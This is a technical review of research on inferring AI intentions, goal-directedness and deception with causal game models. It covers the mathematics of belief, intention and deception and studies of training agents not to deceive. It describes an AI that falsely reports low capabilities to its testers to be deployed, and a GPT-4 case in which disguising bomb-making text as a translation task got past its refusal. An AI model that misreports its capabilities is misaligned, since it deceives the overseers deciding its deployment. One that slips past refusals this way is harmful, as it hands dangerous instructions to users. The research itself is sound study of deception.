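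The translation test is harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate some French text, which was in fact a set of instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so a simple application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations:

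- **The test is wrong.** GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named C-4. It would then resemble Louis, and would not have intended to teach anybody to make a bomb.
- **The test is right.** GPT-4 may have understood the text all along. Its training rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness, and naming C-4 may have made harmlessness weigh more. In that case it may have intended to give the user the instructions.

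In both explanations, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome and also changed either what GPT-4 believed or how it weighed its goals. A useful control would be to name C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, we could attribute the refusal to the name alone. But that result would not tell us which explanation was correct, because both predict it.

A single sentence can strongly affect a language model's choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move in a grid and inserted a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even if the probability was at least 95%. These rates may not carry over to the tests by Ward and colleagues, who changed the user's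 message rather than the model's own reasoning. The paper also used a neutral sentence of similar form as a control, and tests of intention could do the same.

### Measuring effort towards a given goal

A system that fails to pursue a goal may not have that goal, or may just lack the ability to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Their measure is

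(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

The tasks involved stacking simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers asked it to measure a single block as a separate task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that accurately and chose the two with the highest estimates. The model's score is its improvement over random towers divided by the improvement it would achieve at full ability. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, towers at full ability would average 17 cm and the model's own average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

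They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

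The ranking of models was similar across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. But all eight models are now old, and the tests left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short, and the score can't identify that goal.

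### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a test of intention. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in a grid. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key to open it. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Another version had the key but no door. If the model had fetched the key only to open the door, it should have ignored the key in this version.

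The model usually left the useless key alone, but still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest path to the goal, 75% were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The model's policy therefore changed when the key became useless, as the behavioural definition requires for an intended means, but the key still influenced its moves.

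To look for the model's beliefs about the grid, they also trained a small neural network to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been optimal in the decoded one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have resulted from mistaken beliefs.

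This is only weak evidence about what caused the moves. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The decoded grid may therefore leave out much of what the model uses to choose a move.

Researchers can also investigate a past incident by varying its circumstances. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes a method that starts with a record of what a system did and calculates how strongly its behaviour served the suspected goal. If the result is unclear, the method generates similar scenarios and repeats the calculation until there is enough evidence or it reaches a set limit.

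### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The behavioural test works best for a robustly optimal system, which must in some sense know how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) make this precise in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proving that if we know an agent's optimal policy under a large enough set of changes to its environment, we can almost always work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility.

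Suppose a forecaster scores 1 point for correctly predicting whether it will rain and 0 otherwise. The chance of rain is 0.2, which the forecaster knows but we do not. We announce that we will make it rain with probability m, and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is then m + 0.2(1 − m), and the forecaster switches from "dry" to "rain" when this reaches 1/2, at m = 0.375. We see only the switch, but can calculate from it that the original chance of rain was (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

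We can find causes in the same way. If we also force the sky to be cloudy and the forecaster now switches at m = 1/6, the chance of rain under clouds must be 0.4, so clouds cause rain. If forcing a barometer's needle down leaves the switch at 0.375, the needle does not affect rain, however well it predicts rain. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such mixtures of interventions to recover the whole model.

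We can recover a causal model less precisely from an imperfect agent's behaviour. If the forecaster's expected score can be up to 0.1 below the best possible, it may switch its forecast anywhere between a 45% and a 55% chance of rain. We would then estimate the original chance of rain as between 11% and 27%. Richens and Everitt prove that, when this shortfall is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. The recovered graph may also omit weak causal links.

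The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent adapts well to every mixture of *local* interventions, which change a variable's value without taking other variables into account. These include interventions on variables that the agent can't see.
- The agent knows what has changed, but gets no further training.
- We know the agent's utility function.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
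- The agent's decision doesn't affect any other variable that affects its utility.

The words "almost always" are needed because there are rare exceptions. For example, if a variable changes only how much the utility varies and not its average, the variable cannot be detected from the best policy.

The last condition excludes the mouse, whose choice affects its position. It also excludes most cases where intention is of interest, because an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility, and the condition allows nothing between the two. Ward and colleagues cite the theorem in support of their test, but as proved it doesn't cover their examples. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on robust agents with the same conclusion, "even under mediation",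 in its title.

The theorem also recovers only a causal Bayesian network, which can be used to predict the effects of interventions but not to evaluate counterfactuals. Ward and colleagues' definitions involve guaranteeing outcomes in particular settings of the exogenous variables, so applying them requires a structural causal model. Many structural models can fit the same network, as the two coin-toss models at the start showed.

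### General agents and world models

A later theorem covers agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can see completely. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. We give the agent goals made up of as many as n steps. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

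√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose an action works 70% of the time, and we ask the agent to make it work either at most k times out of 100 or more than k times. A competent agent would choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70. We can estimate how often the action works from the value of k at which the agent switches.

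With δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.075, and with goals of up to 10,001 steps it is at most 0.0075. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models. For a rare transition with probability 0.01, however, the bound at 101 steps is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's model could give the transition a probability of zero.

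Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. So the theorem applies only to agents that can plan ahead or behave as if they could.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

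This theorem requires less adaptability from the agent than the 2024 one, and the model it recovers contains less causal information. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, that change at the same moment. The same transition probabilities usually fit both a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. An agent can pursue any goal in the original environment without knowing which model is right, but if somebody intervened on X, it would need to know which one is.

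Both theorems show that an agent's policy contains enough information for somebody else to reconstruct a model. They don't show how the agent stores its model or whether it uses the model to plan. They also don't show that any particular training method will produce such an agent, or that existing language models meet the conditions. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover environments the agent can only partly observe, which include most real ones.

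The recovered model describes the actual environment, whereas intention depends on what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover the agent's own model if we assume the agent acts almost optimally according to its beliefs, true or not, but we still have to know its goal. The 2024 theorem also requires a known utility function, while the test for intention requires a known causal model to infer what the agent wants. An experimenter who knows neither the agent's goals nor its beliefs can't use these results to recover both from its behaviour.

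## Beliefs about other agents, and deception

A standard causal game assumes that the true game is *common knowledge*, which means that all the agents know it, know that the others know it, and so on without end. The prisoner's dilemma where only Alice heard about an offer of shorter sentences broke this assumption, and the outcome depended on what she thought Bob had heard. Hammond and colleagues leave modelling agents' own beliefs to future work.

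### A test that the AI misunderstands

Foxabbott and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reports its own capabilities to a human, who then decides whether to deploy it. Its capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human is testing its honesty, but the AI thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities:

| | True game | Game the AI has in mind |
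|---|---|---|
| The human sees | Capabilities and report | Report only |
| Deploying gives the human 1 | If the report is true | If capabilities are low |
| Deploying gives the human −5 | If the report is false | If capabilities are high |
| Not deploying gives the human | 0 | 0 |

In the true game, the human does best to deploy the AI if and only if its report is true. An AI that knew this would tell the truth, and the human would always deploy it. In the game the AI believes it is playing, it can report low capabilities every time. A human who always heard the same report would expect a payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying the AI, and so would also always deploy it.

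From either game, then, we would predict certain deployment, and we would be wrong. The AI always reports low capabilities, the human can see that this is false 10% of the time, and deploys the AI only in the other 90% of cases. The AI expects a utility of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. (Foxabbott and colleagues write that the human never deploys it, which is true only when its capabilities are high.)

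### The world as it is and as an agent believes it to be

An *objective* model describes the world as it is, or at least as the modeller believes it to be, while a *subjective* model describes it as an agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues use subjective models to define what an agent intends, and objective ones to infer its intentions from its behaviour.

The case of Louis shows why we have to keep the objective model separate from an agent's own model. Louis set out to kill his uncle and ran him over by accident without recognising him. An objective model needs only one variable for whether the uncle lives. Louis's model has two, one for the pedestrian he hits and one for his uncle, with no arrow between them. If we intervene to save the pedestrian, the uncle also survives in the objective model, but in Louis's model the intervention doesn't change whether the uncle lives.

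In the objective model, the accident gives Louis what he wants, so a test for intention based on this model could falsely indicate that he hit the man in order to kill him.

The AI makes a different kind of mistake. Its model has the right variables, but it lacks the information link from capabilities to the human's decision and has the wrong payoffs for the human.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The AI is wrong about the game and also about what the human believes. To represent both, Foxabbott and colleagues define an *incomplete-information MAID*, with three components, ⟨N, S*, 𝒮⟩:

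- N, a set of agents;
- 𝒮, a set of *subjective MAIDs*, each consisting of an ordinary MAID and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the members of 𝒮;
- S*, the member of 𝒮 that describes the world as it is.

Each subjective MAID contains beliefs about subjective MAIDs, which contain further beliefs, so a small set can represent an endless hierarchy. The test needs only two:

| | Game | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
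|---|---|---|---|
| S_H (the objective one) | True game | S_H | S_A |
| S_A | Game the AI has in mind | S_A | S_A |

To find what the human thinks the AI thinks the human believes, we start in the row for S_H, which the human is certain of. There the AI is certain of S_A, and in the row for S_A the human is certain of S_A too. The human therefore knows that the AI thinks they are both in a test of capabilities. The AI believes that the test is common knowledge.

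Agents must also be certain of their own beliefs, so an agent assigns zero probability to any subjective MAID in which it has different beliefs. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which all agents are certain of S*.

A policy now has to cover every combination of observations and available actions that the agent could meet in any of the games, even in games it considers impossible. If two games give an agent the same observations and available actions, the agent must behave the same way in both, because it can't tell them apart.

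### Why Nash equilibrium predicts too little

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their models are equivalent to game trees with incomplete information, at the stage where each agent already has its beliefs. By a known result about trees, at least one Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies therefore exists if there are finitely many subjective MAIDs, every variable has finitely many possible values, and all agents have perfect recall. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy maximises its expected utility under its own beliefs, given the other agents' policies.

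In the test, this requirement hardly restricts the AI. The human is certain of the true game, so they expect to lose nothing by planning to toss a coin in the game the AI has in mind. Given this plan, every report is equally good for the AI. Always reporting low capabilities, always telling the truth and always lying are each part of some equilibrium. The human would then deploy the AI in 90% of cases, all cases or no cases, respectively.

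But the AI has no reason to expect a coin toss. It thinks the human shares its view of the game, and a rational human who shared that view and always heard "low" would deploy the AI. Nash equilibrium requires each agent to act rationally given its own beliefs, but doesn't require agents to expect this of each other.

### Reasoning up from the bottom

Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose a *recursive best response*, which assumes that agents reason about each other's beliefs only to a finite depth. At the bottom of the hierarchy, an agent takes everybody else's policy as fixed, which leaves an ordinary decision problem for one agent. We solve it, replace that agent's beliefs with the resulting policy one level up, and repeat until we reach the objective game. For the test, the steps are:

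1. The AI assumes that the human expects truthful reports.
2. In the game the AI has in mind, a human with this expectation would deploy exactly when the report is "low".
3. The AI therefore always reports low capabilities.
4. The real human foresees this, sees the actual capabilities, and deploys exactly when the report is true.

This gives the deployment rate of 90%. At every level above the bottom, agents respond rationally to what they expect of the others.

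The method assumes that agents never meet a situation they had ruled out. Its answer can also depend heavily on the assumption from which the agents' reasoning starts. If the AI thought that the human expected every report to be false, it would expect the human to deploy it on hearing "high". The AI would then always report high capabilities, and the real human would deploy it only 10% of the time. To use the method, we therefore have to know the starting assumption and how many steps of reasoning the agents take.

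### Harsanyi's types

In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi found a way to treat such games. He gave each agent a *type*, which encodes its private information about payoffs and its beliefs about the others. The types are drawn at random from a probability distribution that every agent knows, the *common prior*, and each agent sees only its own. Uncertainty about which game is being played then becomes uncertainty about a chance event, which standard methods can handle. But agents with a common prior can disagree only if they have observed different things.

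Foxabbott and colleagues show that no common prior fits the test. If p is a common prior over subjective MAIDs, its value for each S′ must be the average of an agent's later beliefs in S′:

p(S′) = ∑ P_i^S(S′) × p(S), for every agent i,

where the sum is over all S in 𝒮, and P_i^S(S′) is the probability that agent i gives to S′ when S is the objective model. The AI gives S_H probability 0 in both rows of the table, so p(S_H) must be 0. The human is nevertheless certain of S_H, and nobody can become certain of something by updating from a prior probability of 0. A textbook that Foxabbott and colleagues cite states that the sets of beliefs with a common prior have measure zero among all possible ones.

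### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer (2014) had already built hierarchies of belief out of MAIDs in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, which first appeared in a journal in 2008. Each *block* of their network is a MAID that represents one mental model. Special variables in a block give the probability, according to one agent, that another agent is using a particular block to make a particular decision. The links between blocks can form loops, as in "I think that you think that I think".

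One of their examples is a baseball game in which Alice's team is batting. She can tell a runner to steal a base, and at the same moment Bob can call a pitch-out, which makes a stealing runner more likely to be out but costs Bob's team something. When Alice's team is leading, Gal and Pfeffer's figures give her these expected payoffs, and Bob's are the negatives of hers:

| | Bob calls a pitch-out | Bob does not |
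|---|---|---|
| A fast runner steals | 42 | 72 |
| A slow runner steals | −26 | −4 |
| The runner stays | 10 | 0 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice should tell a fast runner to steal and a slow one to stay. Bob correctly believes that the runner is slow, but gives 80% probability to Alice thinking the runner is fast. He therefore expects 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 from a pitch-out and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 without one, so he calls it. But Alice also knows that the runner is slow, so the runner stays and Bob loses 10. His only mistake was about Alice's belief. (Gal and Pfeffer report that Bob does not call a pitch-out, which does not follow from the payoffs they print.)

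Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop the assumption of a common prior, although Foxabbott and colleagues describe these networks as assuming one. In this example, which has no common prior, Bob thinks the runner is probably slow, while Alice is certain the runner is fast. With a common prior, an Alice of that type would have to consider a slow runner possible.

Gal and Pfeffer prove that any game with Harsanyi's types can be converted into a network of proportional size. Converting a network into a game with types can make it exponentially larger. They also object that a type mixes facts about the world with an agent's opinions. In poker, for example, a player's type includes both the cards in their hand and their view of how often the opponent bluffs. In a network, the cards are variables that the player observes, and the opinions are separate blocks.

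The networks can also represent agents who don't follow their own best judgement. For each decision, an equilibrium specifies both the best response and the strategy the agent actually uses. For example, a company may know that advertising would make its managers too optimistic about sales, and take this into account when deciding whether to advertise.

Gal and Pfeffer tested a network at rock-paper-scissors, where a program can win only by predicting its opponent. Suppose the opponent's past moves suggest that it will play rock. It might do so, or it might expect the program to answer with paper and so play scissors. It might also expect the program to anticipate scissors and answer with rock, and so play paper. Further reasoning of this kind leads back to the same three moves. The program used the last four rounds to estimate how its opponent was reasoning, then played the best reply.

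It beat all ten leading programs from an earlier tournament, playing ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each. However, the opponents were not at full strength, because Gal and Pfeffer limited them to strategies based on the last 100 rounds and stopped the tournament's winner from switching to random play when it was losing.

### Belief read from behaviour

In all these models, the modeller has to write down what each agent believes. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt instead define belief in structural causal games by what agents do. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the definition, an agent believes a proposition φ if:

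1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true;
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

The main example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

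In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. A target that sees the signaller defend still believes with 90% probability that the signaller is strong, so it doesn't attack.

When the signaller is weak, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The target leaves the signaller alone, as it would if it had observed strength, but it would have attacked if it had observed weakness.

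By this definition, the signaller has no belief about its own strength, although it has just observed that it is weak. It would also have defended if it had observed that it was strong, so its behaviour meets the first condition for both "I am strong" and "I am weak", and the second condition for neither.

We could make the signaller's knowledge visible in the model by adding a decision that depends on it, such as a bet on whether the signaller is strong. What an agent believes therefore depends on which decisions we include in the model. Likewise, a target with no army could not attack anybody, so it would have no belief in this sense about the signaller's strength, and nobody could deceive it about that strength, however convinced it was.

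The definition also ignores degrees of confidence. Suppose a homeowner's only decision is whether to insure a house that has a 1% chance of burning down. A homeowner who insures it acts as though they had observed that it will burn down, and would not have insured it if they had observed that it won't, so the definition implies that they believe it will. It would be more natural to say they think a fire is unlikely but too costly to risk.

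### A definition of deception

With belief defined in this way, an agent S deceives an agent T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision, so that the decision is one of S's reasons for choosing its policy;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

In the war game, we can compare the signaller's policy with the honest one of defending if strong and retreating if weak. Given how the target behaves, the expected utilities are:

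| Signaller's policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always defend | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| Honest | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Honest, with the target sure to leave a weak signaller alone | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3 |

The guarantee in the last row would remove the signaller's reason to bluff, so when a weak signaller defends, it intentionally causes the target not to attack. The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the signaller does not believe this, so all three conditions hold. Compared with honesty, the deception gains the signaller 0.1 and reduces the target's expected utility from 1 to 0.9.

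The target knows that the signaller always defends and that one signaller in ten is weak, but its best choice is still to leave every signaller alone. Deception is therefore possible even when all the agents understand the game.

The third condition requires only that S does not believe φ. If S had to believe that φ was false, the weak signaller would not count as deceiving anybody, because it has no belief about its strength. But the weaker condition is too broad. Suppose a seller sincerely thinks a heater is safe, but would recommend it for the commission even if it wasn't. If the heater is in fact dangerous and a customer buys it, the definition counts this as deception, because the seller's behaviour does not depend on whether the heater is safe. The seller might be careless or unscrupulous, but did not try to make the customer believe anything the seller thought was false.

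We can sometimes rule out deception from the graph alone. By the graphical test for intention, S cannot intentionally cause T's decision if no directed path runs from S's decision through T's decision to S's utility. Deception is also impossible if T observes the variables that φ is about. When φ is false, T's decision is then the same one it makes on observing that φ is false, so T cannot meet both conditions for believing φ.

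Whether an AI deceives a human can depend on whose model we use, as the example of the AI that misunderstands its test shows. When its capabilities are high, the AI reports that they are low. In the true game, the human sees the actual capabilities, so the human forms no false belief and is not deceived. In the game the AI has in mind, the human would believe the report and deploy the AI. The AI intends this, because if the human were sure to deploy it anyway, an honest report would serve it just as well. By the behavioural definition, the AI also does not believe its report, since it would say "low" whatever its capabilities were. All three conditions for deception hold in the AI's subjective model, so we could call this attempted deception.

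### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception in small games where a signaller learned by trial and error while the target's policy stayed fixed. Without any safeguard, the signaller learned to deceive.

One safeguard was a path-specific objective, which makes an agent ignore some of the effects of its actions. During training, this objective removed the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's. In the war game, the signaller was then trained only to choose the action that suited its strength, so it learned the honest policy.

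The other was a *shield*, a program that checks policies before the agent can adopt them. Training starts from a policy known to be honest. When the signaller finds a policy that earns more, the shield compares it with the current policy in every setting of the game and accepts it only if it involves no deception in any of them. The shield also led to the honest policy in the war game.

The two methods differed in a second game, where the target bets on which of three numbers has come up and only the signaller can see the number. The signaller usually gains when the target bets correctly, but in 10% of rounds it gains more if the target bets on the next number. Without a safeguard, the signaller's best policy is to lie in those rounds and tell the truth in the rest. The target still does best to follow the signal, because the signal is right 90% of the time and a guess would be right only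 a third of the time.

With the shield, the signaller learned to report the true number every time. With the path-specific objective, it learned nothing, because it could gain utility in this game only by influencing the target. Removing the arrow stops an agent from deceiving others, but also from informing, teaching or persuading them.

These experiments were a proof of concept, and the games were so simple that we can work out the best policies by hand. The shield needs an honest policy to start from, and nobody has shown that it will then find a good one. Checking every setting soon becomes impractical, since a game with 20 yes-or-no background variables has more than a million. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample instead, but a sample could miss deception that occurs only in rare settings. The check also requires knowing what the target would have done if it had observed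 the truth. In these games the target's policy was given, but for a human target the designer would have to estimate it.
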